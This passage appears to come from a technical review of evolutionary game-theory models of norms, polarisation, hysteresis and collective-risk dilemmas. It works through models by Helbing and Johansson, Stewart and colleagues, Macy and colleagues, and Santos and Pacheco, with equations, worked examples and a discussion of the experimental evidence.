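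If B is negative and C is positive, people gain from matching their partners. Both states in which everyone behaves alike are stable for every f, and the starting state determines which one the population reaches. Helbing and Johansson call such a state a behavioural *norm*. Under either norm, one group acts against its preference.

If B is positive and C negative, people gain from differing from their partners, and no norm is stable. Over a wide range of payoffs, members of the weaker group all behave the same way, while the stronger group splits into two parts that behave differently. The model represents *polarisation* as this split, measured by p, which then lies strictly between 0 and 1.

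The mechanisms that restore cooperation within one group therefore differ in their effects on two groups with opposite preferences. Helbing and Johansson conclude that relatedness, which raises B and C together, tends to produce subcultures, while repeated meetings, which raise only C, tend to produce shared norms.

### When a minority gives up its own behaviour

Helbing and Johansson also use a second set of payoffs, which makes the norm case easier to follow. A person earns b for following their own preference, c for matching their partner, and b + c for doing both. Then B = b − c and C = b + c. The advantage of following one's own preference becomes b + c(2X − 1) in group 1 and b − c(2X − 1) in group 2.

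Suppose that 80% of the people in a town speak language 1, 20% speak language 2, and each person habitually uses one language in public. Let c = 1. If everyone uses their own language, X = 0.8, and a member of the minority gains b − 0.6 by using language 2 instead of language 1. Separate languages are therefore stable if b > 0.6, and below that value the minority switches to language 1. In general, the minority switches when b/c < 2f − 1, which is equivalent to |C|/|B| < f/(1 − f), where f/(1 − f) = 4 in this town.

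The change is discontinuous and shows hysteresis. Once everyone uses language 1, a member of the minority gains b − 1 by returning to language 2, so the minority language comes back only if b rises above 1. When b is between 0.6 and 1, the town can have either one public language or two, depending on its history. If the groups are almost equal in size, this lower limit is close to zero.

A mirror-image threshold lies at |C|/|B| = (1 − f)/f, here 1/4. Below it, b is so negative that (0, 0), where the groups have swapped behaviours, becomes stable alongside the two norms. This transition is also discontinuous. At |C|/|B| = 1, where b = 0, the stable outcomes stay where they are and only the unstable rest points exchange roles. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Populations with Conflicting Interactions* classifies this as a continuous transition, although it visibly changes only the basins of attraction.

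The larger group's preference doesn't always become the norm. With b = 0.5, language 1 gains ground among its native speakers as long as X is above 1/4, and language 2 gains among its own as long as X is below 3/4. In *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, Helbing, Yu and colleagues (2014) simulated this game on a grid where each individual met others within a radius of ten sites and switched behaviour at random with a small probability. When half of each group initially followed its own preference, the majority's behaviour became the norm. When 25% of the majority and 90% of the minority initially followed their own preferences, the minority's behaviour became the norm. The replicator equation also predicts this second outcome, because X starts at 0.22, just under the 1/4 boundary. The average payoff is then 1.1, compared with 1.4 under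 the majority's norm and 1.18 if everyone had kept to their own language, yet nobody can gain by deviating alone.

In the replicator equation, if half of each group starts out using its own language, the minority's use of language 2 first rises from 50% to about 65%, while the majority moves to language 1 even faster. When X passes 3/4, the minority's trend reverses and language 2 disappears. Helbing and Johansson cite such reversals as a reason not to use the current trend to predict which side will win.

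Social pressure works through the same thresholds. If people lose an amount δ whenever they differ from their partner, B falls by δ and C rises by δ, which is equivalent to raising c by δ. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, nobody would give up their own language voluntarily. Once δ exceeds 1, the 20% minority gives up its language, and the norm then lasts until δ drops below 0.2. Helbing and colleagues found similar persistence in grid simulations where local majorities put pressure on dissenters. Once a norm had formed, it remained even after they cut the pressure to a quarter of its strength. They also found that fining people for behaving differently from the punisher established norms more effectively than fining them for violating the punisher's private preference.

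### Polarisation and the "revolution"

Now suppose C is negative and |C| increases, with B = 1 and f still at 0.8. People gain from differing from their partners, so behaviour 1 becomes less attractive to group 1 as it becomes more common. The thresholds are at |C| = 0.25, 1 and 4.

| C | p (group 1 on behaviour 1) | q (group 2 on behaviour 2) | Total share of behaviour 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
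| −0.5 | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| −0.9 | 66% | 100% | 53% |
| −1.1 | 35% | 0% | 48% |
| −2 | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| −5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

A single group would start to split as soon as C turned negative. With two groups, group 2 provides enough of behaviour 2 that behaviour 1 stays worthwhile for everyone in group 1 until |C| reaches 0.25. Then some members of group 1 switch to behaviour 2, and p falls gradually from 100% as x₀/f. It also reaches zero gradually, at |C| = 4, so both outer transitions are continuous.

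The transition at |C| = 1 is discontinuous. Group 1 is large enough to adjust its mixture until both behaviours give its members equal payoffs, which holds X at x₀. Group 2's advantage from following its preference is then B + C, which is +0.1 at C = −0.9 and −0.1 at C = −1.1. Since all members of group 2 face the same payoffs, they all change together. As they move from behaviour 2 to behaviour 1, members of group 1 move the other way until both behaviours again give them equal payoffs. At the threshold, p drops from 62.5% to 37.5% and q from 100% to zero.

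As q jumps, the total share X of behaviour 1 declines smoothly through one half. The transition is therefore visible when q is the order parameter, but not to someone who counts behaviours without recording which group people belong to. There is no hysteresis, because each side of the threshold has only one stable state. At |C| = 1 exactly, every state with X = 1/2 is a rest point, and the starting state determines where on that line the population stops.

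Helbing and Johansson call the jump a revolution when |C| falls below 1, because every member of the weaker group then switches from the behaviour the stronger group prefers to the one their own group prefers. They compare this to abrupt regime shifts in history and to revolutions caused by class conflict. They also note that the weaker group always sides with the minority within the stronger group, which they liken to the tacit alliances of protest movements. The total share of behaviour 1 is exactly what the stronger group would have reached by itself, so in their view the stronger group controls the weaker one.

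The equations support a more modest reading. In terms of b and c, B + C equals 2b, so the threshold is b = 0. Above it, a player's "preferred" behaviour gives the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either behaviour. Below it, the behaviour is preferred only in the sense that R exceeds P. If all members of a group share one incentive, they will switch behaviour when that incentive changes sign, and no struggle for control is needed to explain the switch. The stronger group's "control" over the total is also a side effect, because its members offset whatever the weaker group does.

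The change can also be slow. The long-run state jumps as the payoffs vary, but near the threshold the advantage that drives the change is tiny. Suppose C moves from −0.9 to −1.1 when 1% of group 2 already uses behaviour 1. Group 1 can respond within a few units of time, but it takes roughly 100 units until 99% of group 2 has switched. An abrupt change in real time would require a large shift in payoffs, or people who react to each other more strongly than imitation allows.

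If the groups are equally strong, all three thresholds coincide at |C| = |B|. The population then jumps from everybody following their own preference to everybody following the other group's, without either group splitting.

### Why people must meet both their own group and the other

The new thresholds disappear if either kind of meeting is missing. Without meetings between the groups, each group plays the single-group game. With B = 1 and C = −0.9, each would settle at 53% following its own preference, and that share would change smoothly as C passed −1.

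Without meetings inside the groups, the equations reduce to

dp/dt = (1 − f) p(1 − p) [qB + (1 − q)C]

dq/dt = f q(1 − q) [pB + (1 − p)C].

Power now affects only the speed of change, not which states are stable. If B is negative and C positive, the two norms are the only stable outcomes. This is a version of the *battle of the sexes*, a game in which two partners want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Subcultures are impossible here because nobody meets anyone who shares their preference. If B is positive and C negative, both groups follow their own preference or both follow the other's, and neither group is split.

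*Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) reached a matching result for players who interact with everyone but imitate only those with similar tastes. Opposite behaviours can coexist stably in its coordination game, but not in the battle of the sexes, where players have two separate roles.

More contact between the groups can also destabilize subcultures. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Populations with Conflicting Interactions* includes a version in which people meet the other group ν times as often as in the basic model. Its equations imply that subcultures among people who like to match are stable only if C/|B| exceeds νf/(1 − f). In the town with b = 0.7, two languages can coexist at ν = 1 because C/|B| = 1.7/0.3 ≈ 5.7, which exceeds the threshold of 4. At ν = 1.5 the threshold rises to 6, and the minority language disappears.

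### Experiments with conflicting preferences

Helbing and Johansson suggested testing their predictions in the laboratory, with several groups, random matching and systematic changes in the payoffs. Goyal, Hernández and colleagues (2019), in *Integration and Diversity*, ran an experiment that comes close to the norm case, though with fixed groups of 15 instead of random matching. In each group, eight people preferred the action "up" and seven preferred "down". Everyone knew everyone else's preference, and the group played for 20 rounds. In the condition where all 15 were connected, players who chose their preferred action earned 4 points for every person who made the same choice, themselves included. Players who chose the other action earned 2 points per person. In the model's terms, B = −2 and C = 4, so C/|B| = 2, which is greater than f/(1 − f) = 8/7. The model therefore predicts that both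 norms and the split into subcultures are stable.

Five of the six groups converged on the majority's action, and in the sixth everyone kept to their own preference. In another condition, the players first chose whom to connect with, at no cost, and then chose their actions. They formed about 95 of the 105 possible links, yet in all six groups each side chose its preferred action.

The starting states explain much of the difference. The majority chose "up" almost from the first round in both conditions. If two of the seven minority members also choose "up", each of the other five earns 5 × 4 = 20 points by staying with "down" and 11 × 2 = 22 by switching to "up". If only one chooses "up", each of the others earns 24 by staying and 20 by switching. The replicator equation gives the same boundary, with five sevenths of the minority choosing "down". When all links were fixed, about 40% of the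 minority started with "up", well past the boundary, and over 80% chose it by the tenth round. When players chose their links, about 90% of the minority started with "down", and about 95% chose it by the tenth round.

The equations don't explain why the minority started out more determined when it could choose its links. Goyal and colleagues think that players used their choice of links to settle a complicated coordination problem quickly. The minority lost little by this, since its members earn 28 points per round with separate actions, compared with 30 under the majority's norm. Majority members earn 32 instead of 60. In the experiment, the minority's average earnings did not differ significantly between the conditions, because agreement on a common action took longer to reach.

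With payoffs of 4 and 2, the model predicts that subcultures are stable only if the minority makes up more than a third of the population. Consistent with this, groups split 12 to 3 conformed to the majority's action whether or not they could choose their links. When Goyal and colleagues returned to groups split 8 to 7 and charged for links, all six groups separated into two networks with almost no connections between them, and the members of each network chose their own common action.

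Other experiments also suggest that people who cannot avoid each other conform. *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (2017) cites laboratory results in which fully connected groups usually coordinated completely, even when preferences were split almost 50–50. It adds that this leaves a large minority doing something they don't like.

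In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) gave 36 students one minute to agree on red or blue over a computer network, where each could see only their neighbours' choices. Some earned more for red and others for blue, for instance $1.25 against $0.75, but nobody earned anything unless the choice was unanimous. In 54 of the 81 runs, 18 students preferred each colour, and they reached agreement in 31 of these. They agreed in 14 of the 18 runs where most links joined students with opposite preferences, compared with 17 of the 36 where links between students with the same preference were at least as common. This fits the effect of ν, although a game that pays only for unanimity differs from a series of meetings in pairs.

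All these experiments reward players for matching, so they can test the model's predictions about norms and subcultures but not about polarisation. A test of the "revolution" would need two groups whose members gain from differing, and payoffs that move |C| past |B|.

### What power, payoffs and preferences stand for

Helbing and Johansson let f stand for a group's size, but also for its money, weapons, status or charisma. In the equations, f is only the weight of group 1 in what each person experiences. Size fits this role well in a mixed population. Wealth fits only if meetings with rich people count for more, by the same factor for everyone.

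In their remaining 27 runs, Kearns and colleagues gave a minority of 6, 9 or 14 students the best-connected positions in the network and a preference for the opposite colour to everyone else's. The students agreed in 24 runs, every time on the minority's colour. Typically the majority's colour led at first, and then the group switched to the minority's. Giese, Gaisbauer and colleagues (2023), in *The role of position in consensus dynamics of polarizable networks*, found a similar effect in 156 networks of seven people, two of whom had incentives to favour conflicting options. Of those two, the one with more neighbours was more likely to win the group over. In the model's terms, f is closer to a group's share of everyone's contacts than to its share of the population.

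The model also simplifies by using the same B and C for both groups and for every meeting. A person's payoff depends on what the partner does and never on the partner's group, which leaves out favouritism and hostility between groups. Giving the groups different values can change the outcome. In an example by Helbing and Johansson, the groups are equally strong, group 1 has B = −1 and C = 2, and group 2 has B = −1 and C = −2. Group 2 then faces a prisoner's dilemma in which its own behaviour always gives the lower payoff, so q falls to zero. With all of group 2 using behaviour 1, that behaviour has a share of at least one half, which is enough to give it the higher payoff for group 1 as well, and everyone ends up using it.

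Helbing and Johansson also keep preferences fixed. In their model, a group that has adopted the other's behaviour never comes to like it, and its members return to their own as soon as the payoffs favour doing so. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail for technical standards, where people who join the majority may change their preferences as well. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents*, let both behaviour and preferences change. Each person in their model has an action and an opinion between −1 and 1. People revise the two together, influenced by others' actions and opinions and by a wish to keep their own action and opinion consistent. Liang and colleagues derive conditions under which a whole population of coordinating agents adopts and supports one action. If preferences adapt like this,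 a norm becomes harder to reverse than Helbing and Johansson's thresholds suggest, because b shrinks for the group that gave way and may eventually change sign.

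## Polarisation that does not reverse

In the model of Helbing and Johansson, the stronger group stays split only while its members gain from differing, and it reunites along the same path when the payoffs change back. Other models, which measure polarisation by whom people deal with, what they believe or how they vote, produce a split that outlasts its cause. The only model that researchers have fitted to decades of votes, however, turns out to be reversible.

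### Safe partners and profitable ones

Stewart, McCarty and Bryson (2020), in *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline*, modelled the choice between dealing with one's own group and dealing with outsiders. The population is split into two equal groups. Each person has n dealings and a strategy p, the probability of choosing a partner from their own group each time. A dealing with an insider succeeds with probability qᵢ and then pays Bᵢ, while one with an outsider succeeds with probability qₒ and then pays Bₒ. Failures pay nothing. Outsiders are riskier but more profitable partners, on the assumption that strangers bring new knowledge but are harder to coordinate with. The standard values are n = 5, qᵢ = 1, Bᵢ = 0.5, qₒ = 0.6 and Bₒ = 1, so a dealing pays 0.6 on average with an outsider and 0.5 with an insider. Polarisation is the population's average p.

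What people try to raise is their utility, which depends on m, their average benefit per dealing, and on θ, the state of the economy:

w = [1 + αn(m + θ)] / [1 + e^(−h(m + θ))], with h = 10 and α = 0.02.

The denominator produces a poverty line at m = −θ. Well above the line, utility rises slowly with income. Around the line it drops steeply. With the standard values, the formula gives these average utilities:

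| State of the economy θ | Insiders only | Outsiders only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.150 | 1.160 |
| 0 | 1.043 | 1.040 |
| −0.3 | 0.898 | 0.884 |
| −0.8 | 0.046 | 0.244 |

In a good economy nobody is near the line, so people do best by relying on outsiders, who provide more on average. At θ = −0.3, the line is at 0.3 per dealing. Insiders always provide 0.5, but someone who relies on outsiders falls below the line about 9% of the time, when at most one dealing in five succeeds. At θ = −0.8, insiders can never provide enough, but someone who relies on outsiders reaches the line about a third of the time, when at least four dealings in five succeed. Stewart and colleagues call this last case gambling for redemption.

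People compare themselves with a randomly chosen person from either group and are more likely to copy that person's strategy if that person has a higher utility. In the model so far, polarisation changes as the economy declines and reverses when it recovers, because a partner's strategy does not matter.

It becomes irreversible once outsiders have to agree to the deal. Suppose an approach to an outsider succeeds with probability qₒ(1 − p), where p is the outsider's own strategy. The more others keep to their own group, the less reason anyone has to approach an outsider. The preprint of the same title, Stewart, McCarty and Bryson (2018), derives the boundary between the two basins of attraction in a good economy:

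p* = 1 − qᵢBᵢ / (qₒBₒ).

With the standard values, p* = 1/6. A population that chooses insiders less often than this moves towards p = 0, and one that chooses them more often moves towards p = 1. Full polarisation is stable in every economy, because a lone person who approaches outsiders is always turned away.

When the economy declines, the boundary moves towards zero. The utility formula puts the critical threshold at about θ = 0.05, below which openness is unstable and the population moves to p = 1. If θ then returns to 1, openness is stable again, but the population remains in the basin of p = 1. Growth cannot remove that basin, because θ does not appear in p*. Everyone would be better off after escaping it, but that would require more than five sixths of the population to become open to outsiders at the same time. A brief slump may do no lasting harm if the economy recovers before the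 average p exceeds 17%.

Rising inequality can have the same effect without any decline in the average. In the simulations, a tenth of the population becomes richer while the rest become poorer. The poorer majority turns to insiders, the wealthy do the same because outsiders now refuse to interact with them, and the split remains when inequality falls again. Stewart told Dolan (2020), in an interview for *New research shows how economic inequality can provoke polarization*, that polarisation is much harder to reverse than to prevent, but that the model covers only one mechanism.

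The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that people have few dealings, since luck averages out over many. When dealings with outsiders yield 20% more on average, as in the standard case, and outsiders' success does not depend on their own strategies, people turn to insiders only if they have fewer than about ten dealings. If the advantage is only 2%, people can turn to insiders even with more than a hundred dealings. The second assumption is that people who never seek out outsiders also refuse them. If they accepted more than five sixths of outsiders' approaches, outsiders would again be the better choice in a good economy and full polarisation would be unstable. An experiment could measure this acceptance rate.

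Existing evidence links polarisation to inequality but does not show whether polarisation persists when inequality falls. Stewart and colleagues compared income inequality with *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other one. They used 153 observations, one for each US state and Washington, DC, in each of the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections. The two were clearly correlated (t = 5.2), although race and education had effects at least as strong. *Economic Threats, Political and National Identification Predict Affective Polarization*, which surveyed the same people in Spain repeatedly, found that respondents became more hostile to opposing partisans when they came to see the distribution of wealth as less fair. Testing irreversibility would require data from places where inequality rose and later fell. If polarisation fell back along the path by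 which it had risen, that would count against the model.

### Sweeping a parameter up and down

Few models allow a formula like the one for p*, so researchers usually look for thresholds by simulation, sweeping a parameter up and then down as Hintze and Adami did for the public goods game. The simulation runs until polarisation settles, then continues from that state after each small change in the parameter. If polarisation follows different curves on the way up and on the way down, each jump marks a threshold.

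In the model of Stewart and colleagues, an open population stays at p = 0 as θ falls from 1 to about 0.05, where p jumps to 1. When θ rises again, p does not jump.

Lag can also separate the curves, as it may have done in Hintze and Adami's runs without punishment. Repeating the sweep at half the speed helps distinguish the two causes, because a gap caused by lag shrinks while a gap between two stable states hardly changes. This check is harder in small populations, since a very slow sweep gives them more time to cross the boundary early by chance.

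Another method avoids lag by running the model twice at every parameter value, once from an unpolarised state and once from a fully polarised one. Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) used it on a simulated legislature in *Polarization and tipping points*. Their model is of opinion change, so it has no payoffs and agents do not copy more successful ones.

The legislature has two parties of 50 members, who hold positions between −1 and 1 on ten issues. At each step, one member meets another at random. The distance between them is

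D = β × (party distance) + (1 − β) × (issue distance),

where both distances run from 0 to 1 and β is the strength of party identity. The member moves towards the other's positions with probability 1/(1 + e^(10(D − 1 + α))) and otherwise moves away from them. The parameter α measures intolerance.

Members begin with random opinions, so party is initially unrelated to policy views. At α = 0.1, the parties separate abruptly once β passes a critical value, and they reunite only when β falls far below it. At α = 0.3, the parties separate at a much lower β and never reunite, even when β is lowered to 0.

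Weakening party identity achieves so little because, when the parties take opposite positions on every issue, both distances in the formula equal 1, and so does D, whatever the value of β. Members of different parties then attract each other in 27% of meetings at α = 0.1 and in 5% at α = 0.3. When they do, they move very little, because the step towards another member shrinks with distance.

Macy and colleagues also simulated a shared threat, such as a pandemic, as an additional issue on which everyone initially agrees. If the threat carries enough weight, it pulls the parties together on the other issues as well, but if it carries too little, the old disagreements spread to it. At intermediate weights, the result depends on how polarised the legislature already is, and partly on chance. With α = β = 0.5 and a weight of 0.45, a threat that arrived when extremism had reached 0.65 on a scale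 from 0 to 1 reunited the parties in about half of the runs.

Macy and colleagues cite mask wearing, which became a partisan symbol in the United States, but they do not claim that their model predicts accurately. The example is consistent with a threat that carries too little weight to reverse polarisation, though other explanations could also fit it. If a legislature's parties drew together again as soon as party identity weakened to its earlier level, that would be evidence against the hysteresis.

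### Fitting the votes of the US Congress

An earlier model does use voting records. Lu, Gao and Szymanski (2019), in *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government*, describe Congress by a single number x, the average difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who vote yes on a bill. Polarisation x and collaboration 1 − x turn into each other:

dx/dt = c(1 − x)xᵃu − cx(1 − x)ᵃ(1 − u).

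Here c sets the speed, and u, the "polarisation utility", measures how much legislators gain from partisan voting, for instance in votes or campaign money. The exponent a determines how strongly the current level attracts more of the same. Setting dx/dt to zero gives, besides x = 0 and x = 1, the rest point at which

x/(1 − x) = [u/(1 − u)]^(1/(1 − a)).

If a is below 1, this rest point is stable and the starting level doesn't affect the outcome. If a is above 1, it is unstable and separates the basins of full consensus and full polarisation. Both extremes are then stable at every u strictly between 0 and 1, so changing u moves the boundary but never removes the polarised state, which makes polarisation irreversible. At a = 2, the equation is c times the replicator equation of a coordination game with B = −(1 − u) and C = u, and its boundary lies at x = 1 − u.

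Lu and colleagues fitted the equation to 30 Congresses, from the 85th to the 114th, using ten measurements of x from each. They assumed that a and c were the same throughout, and estimated u and the initial x separately for each Congress. The best fit was a = 0.7, at which the equation has a single stable level and no tipping point.

At a = 0.7 the system is reversible, but small changes in u still have large effects. The estimated u averaged about 0.39 from the 86th to the 100th Congress and 0.57 afterwards, which raises the stable level of polarisation from about 18% to about 72%. According to the fit, polarisation would fall back to the lower level if u returned to its earlier average, though elections reset x every two years and most Congresses end before x reaches its stable level.

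The model gives the correct direction of change within 28 of the 30 Congresses, but Lu and colleagues estimated u from the same votes, which weakens this result as support for the model. A value of u that fits rising polarisation will nearly always predict a rise. A stricter test would estimate u from earlier data or another source, such as campaign spending, and then forecast the votes.

The estimate of a also rests on the assumption that u does not depend on x. Lu and colleagues suggest that polarised politicians may polarise their voters, who would then reward partisan voting more. This feedback could create a tipping point even with a below 1. The fit is therefore evidence that legislators' influence on each other does not make polarisation irreversible, but it leaves open whether the feedback between Congress and its voters could.

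### Two camps and the ties between them

People can also change whom they listen to. Wang, Liu and Wu (2025), in *The stability of bi-polarization on dynamical directed graphs*, studied a network in which each person is neutral or belongs to one of two opposing camps, + and −. Occasionally someone copies the opinion of a randomly chosen person they follow. Members of opposing camps never copy each other directly, so anyone who changes sides must first become neutral. Much more often, a tie breaks and one of the two people connects to someone else. Ties break at rate K₀ between people who agree, K₁ between a camp member and a neutral, and K₂ between opponents, so they last 1/K₀, 1/K₁ and 1/K₂ on average.

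These lifetimes define a game whose strategies are the three opinions and whose payoffs are how long a tie between each pair of opinions lasts. Nobody in the model tries to maximise these payoffs, but they determine whom people copy. Suppose that the two camps are equally large. Ties through which camp members could become neutral are then as common as ties through which neutrals could join a camp, so the balance depends on how many other ties each side has. Camp members with many lasting ties to allies and opponents rarely pick a neutral person to copy, so the opinion with the higher payoff spreads.

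Wang and colleagues proved that, if K₀ is less than K₁, the two-camp state is stable exactly when

1/K₁ − 1/K₂ < 1/K₀ − 1/K₁.

This is also exactly the condition for the derived game to have an *interior Nash equilibrium*, a mixture of all three opinions in which nobody would gain by switching. Rearranged, the condition is that a tie with a neutral lasts less time than the average of a tie with an ally and a tie with an opponent. Long-lasting ties between opponents therefore help to keep the camps apart, because they take the place of ties with neutrals and never change anyone's mind.

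For K₀ = 0.2, K₁ = 0.6 and K₂ = 0.3, the three lifetimes are 5, 1.7 and 3.3. The condition holds, and the interior equilibrium, which is unstable, has 43% neutrals and 29% in each camp. When the two camps are equal in size, neutrals die out if they start below 43% and take over if they start above it.

The end of polarisation can be irreversible in this model. If K₁ falls below 0.24, so that ties with neutrals last longer, a few neutrals can spread between two equal camps until everyone is neutral. Raising K₁ back to 0.6 does not restore the camps, because neutral consensus is stable whenever K₀ is less than K₁. Very unequal camps may still persist when the theorem's condition for a stable two-camp state fails, because that condition requires every division between the camps to be stable.

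Wang and colleagues tested the criterion on two Twitter debates. They inferred how fast each type of tie breaks from the number of ties of that type, since a type that is rarer than expected by chance must break faster. The criterion was met among 25,338 users in the 2016 US presidential debates, and the two camps persisted. It was not met in the Italian vaccination debate, where the shares of the three opinions varied widely.

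The Italian result is fragile. The estimated rates are in the proportion 0.55 : 0.98 : 25.03, and the conclusion would reverse if ties with neutrals broke only 10% faster. Neutrals made up 0.5% of users, so the estimate for their ties is based on few ties. Both conclusions were also reached after the outcome was known, and both assume that ties change much faster than opinions. A harder test of the criterion would be to measure how long ties last early in a debate and predict whether its neutral users will disappear. A debate that met the condition but still drifted back from two camps to neutrality would be evidence against the criterion.

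### When the cause never goes away

A split can also persist because people differ permanently. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, analysed a game in which two players who choose A earn 4 each and two who choose B earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the A player earns nothing and the B player earns 3. Everyone prefers that all choose A, but A is risky. Someone who cares only about the average payoff chooses A if more than two thirds of the population do.

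In their example, 30% of people like risk and choose A as soon as 2% of the population do. The other 70% dislike risk and choose A only once 88% do. When the first group plays A and the second plays B, nobody wants to change. The average payoff is then 1.97, less than if everyone played B.

Mohammadi and colleagues then let people make rare mistakes. Moving from universal B to the split takes mistakes by about 2% of the population, and moving back takes 28%. Moving from universal A to the split takes 12%, and moving back takes 58%. Since entering the split takes fewer mistakes than leaving it in both cases, a large population spends almost all its time in the split when mistakes are rare, wherever it started. This happens whenever the share p of risk-seekers satisfies 2τ₁ < p < 2τ₂ − 1, where τ₁ and τ₂ are the shares of A that the two groups require. Here that range is 4% to 76%.

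This split depends on present attitudes, so changing them can end it. If enough risk-averse people became as risk-seeking as the others to bring the risk-seeking share above 76%, universal A would become the long-run outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues show that an intervention must both reach enough people and change them enough, and that more of one cannot make up for too little of the other. These results are theorems about idealised players, and the paper reports no experiment with people.

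### Splits that heal slowly

Some divisions that look permanent are a stage in adapting to change. *Critical transition between cohesive and population-dividing responses to change* (Muneepeerakul, Qubbaj and colleagues, 2012) applies the replicator equation to a continuous range of strategies s. The population starts out concentrated around the best strategy, then conditions suddenly change and a different strategy becomes best. If the rewards R(s) stay fixed after that, the population density at s after time t is proportional to its initial density times e^(tR(s)).

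When the optimal strategy changes, either the whole population moves towards the new optimum together, or a second group forms near it while the first stays behind. For a bell-shaped reward curve of width σ, the population divides if the optimum moves by more than (3√3/2)σ, or about 2.6σ. *How Does a Divided Population Respond to Change?* (Qubbaj, Muneepeerakul and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of σ = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.26. Far from the optimum the curve is almost flat, so people near the old strategy gain almost nothing from small adjustments. The few who already use a very different strategy earn much more, and their numbers grow. If rewards fall ever more steeply with distance from the optimum, as on an inverted parabola, the population never divides.

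The old group always disappears eventually, but this may take a long time. Suppose the optimum moves by Δ and the initial strategies have standard deviation D. The density at the new optimum overtakes the density at the old one after time Δ²/(2D²g), where g is the difference in reward. With Δ = 0.3, σ = 0.1, D = 0.04 and a maximum reward of 1, this takes about 28 units of time. Halving D raises this to about 114. Someone observing for only a short period could easily mistake such a division for a stable one.

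If a population is already divided, moving the optimum to a point between the groups can divide it further. In one simulation by Qubbaj and colleagues, the optimum moved midway between two groups, 0.3 from each. Two new groups formed, and all four coexisted for a while before the old ones vanished and the new ones merged.

Stewart and colleagues recommend a safety net as protection against polarisation, but in this model limiting losses flattens the reward curve far from the optimum, which is the condition for a population to divide. In their model, poverty drives people away from outsiders, whereas in this one, protection removes the pressure to adapt. A safety net could therefore prevent a lasting split and still prolong a temporary one.

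Muneepeerakul and colleagues relate their model to the transition from planned to market economies. Rapid reforms in Eastern Europe met divisions and reversals, while Hungary and China reformed more gradually and remained more cohesive. The researchers offer this comparison only as an illustration, since they had no data on how the populations' strategies changed, and the countries differed in much more than the speed of reform. Repeated surveys during a reform could test the model by showing whether a second group forms only after large shifts, and whether the old group then shrinks.

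## Groups that must reach a target or risk losing everything

In the public goods game, each contribution returns the same amount to the contributor whatever the others do. Many joint projects, such as building a dam to hold back a flood, work only if the group reaches a target. A contribution then benefits the contributor only when it decides whether the group reaches that target. How often this happens depends on how common contributors are, and this dependence is enough to produce a fold in a mixed population with only two strategies.

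*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the *collective-risk dilemma*, in which a group must reach a target or risk losing everything, and tested it on students. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) turned it into an evolutionary game.

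### When a contribution pays

People meet in random groups of N, each with an endowment b. A contributor gives up a share c of the endowment, and a defector gives nothing. If at least M members contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, all of them lose it with probability r, the risk. (In the public goods game r stood for the multiplier, but here it is a probability.)

Whether one member should contribute depends on what the other N − 1 do. If M or more of them contribute, the group is safe anyway. If fewer than M − 1 do, it fails anyway. In both cases the contribution costs cb and achieves nothing. If exactly M − 1 others contribute, the member is *pivotal*, and contributing removes a risk r of losing b. When a share x of the population contributes, the chance of being pivotal is

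Γ(x) = [(N−1)! / ((M−1)! (N−M)!)] x^(M−1) (1−x)^(N−M),

and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) b [rΓ(x) − c].

Contributors therefore spread when the risk times the chance of being pivotal exceeds the cost.

The slope of Γ, the chance of being pivotal, has the same sign as (M − 1) − (N − 1)x. If M lies strictly between 1 and N, Γ therefore rises until x = (M−1)/(N−1), where the other members supply M − 1 contributions on average, and falls after that. Rest points between 0 and 1 lie where Γ(x) = c/r. If c/r is above the peak of Γ, there are none, and everyone ends up defecting. If c/r is below the peak, there are two. The lower one is unstable because extra contributors make contributing more worthwhile there, and the upper one is stable because they make it less worthwhile. The two appear together in a fold when r = c/Γ((M−1)/(N−1)).

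Universal defection is stable however large the risk. When everyone defects, no single contribution can bring the group to its target, so the slope at x = 0 is always −cb. This transition is equilibrium creation in Helbing and Lozano's classification. For groups of three that need two contributors, Γ = 2x(1 − x), and the equation is the same as in their group-pressure game with K = r/c, apart from the speed of the dynamics.

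If one contributor is enough to meet the target, the chance of being pivotal is highest when nobody contributes, so any risk above c produces a single stable mixture, as in a snowdrift game. If everyone must contribute, that chance rises with x up to x = 1, so a risk above c produces a stag hunt.

### A group of six

Santos and Pacheco's main example uses N = 6, M = 3 and c = 0.1. With these values, Γ(x) = 10x²(1 − x)³, which peaks at 0.3456 when x = 0.4. The critical risk is 0.1/0.3456, or about 0.29.

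| Risk r | Unstable share of contributors | Stable share of contributors | Groups that reach the target in the stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 46% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 72% | 95% |
| 1 | 12% | 74% | 95% |

Universal defection is a second stable state at every risk above 0.29. A population that believes the risk is 0.9 can sustain 72% contributors, but it will lose them all if it comes to believe the risk is 0.25. Restoring the earlier belief does not bring them back, because even when failure means certain loss, contributing spreads only if at least 12% already contribute.

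Santos and Pacheco note that a more demanding target makes cooperation more complete but harder to start. For example, at r = 0.9, raising the target M from 2 to 5 increases the stable share of cooperators from 55% to 98%, but it also increases the share needed at the start from about 2% to 45%.

As a simplification, the formula subtracts the contribution even from people who then lose everything, so a contributor in a ruined group ends up below zero. If a disaster instead takes only what people have left, contributors in ruined groups lose less to it than defectors do, which lowers the average cost of contributing. In the example, this barely moves the fold, with the critical risk falling only from 0.29 to 0.26, and the stable share of contributors at r = 0.9 remains about 73%. The barrier shrinks much more, as the share of contributors needed at the start drops from 13% to about 4%.

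### Small populations and random errors

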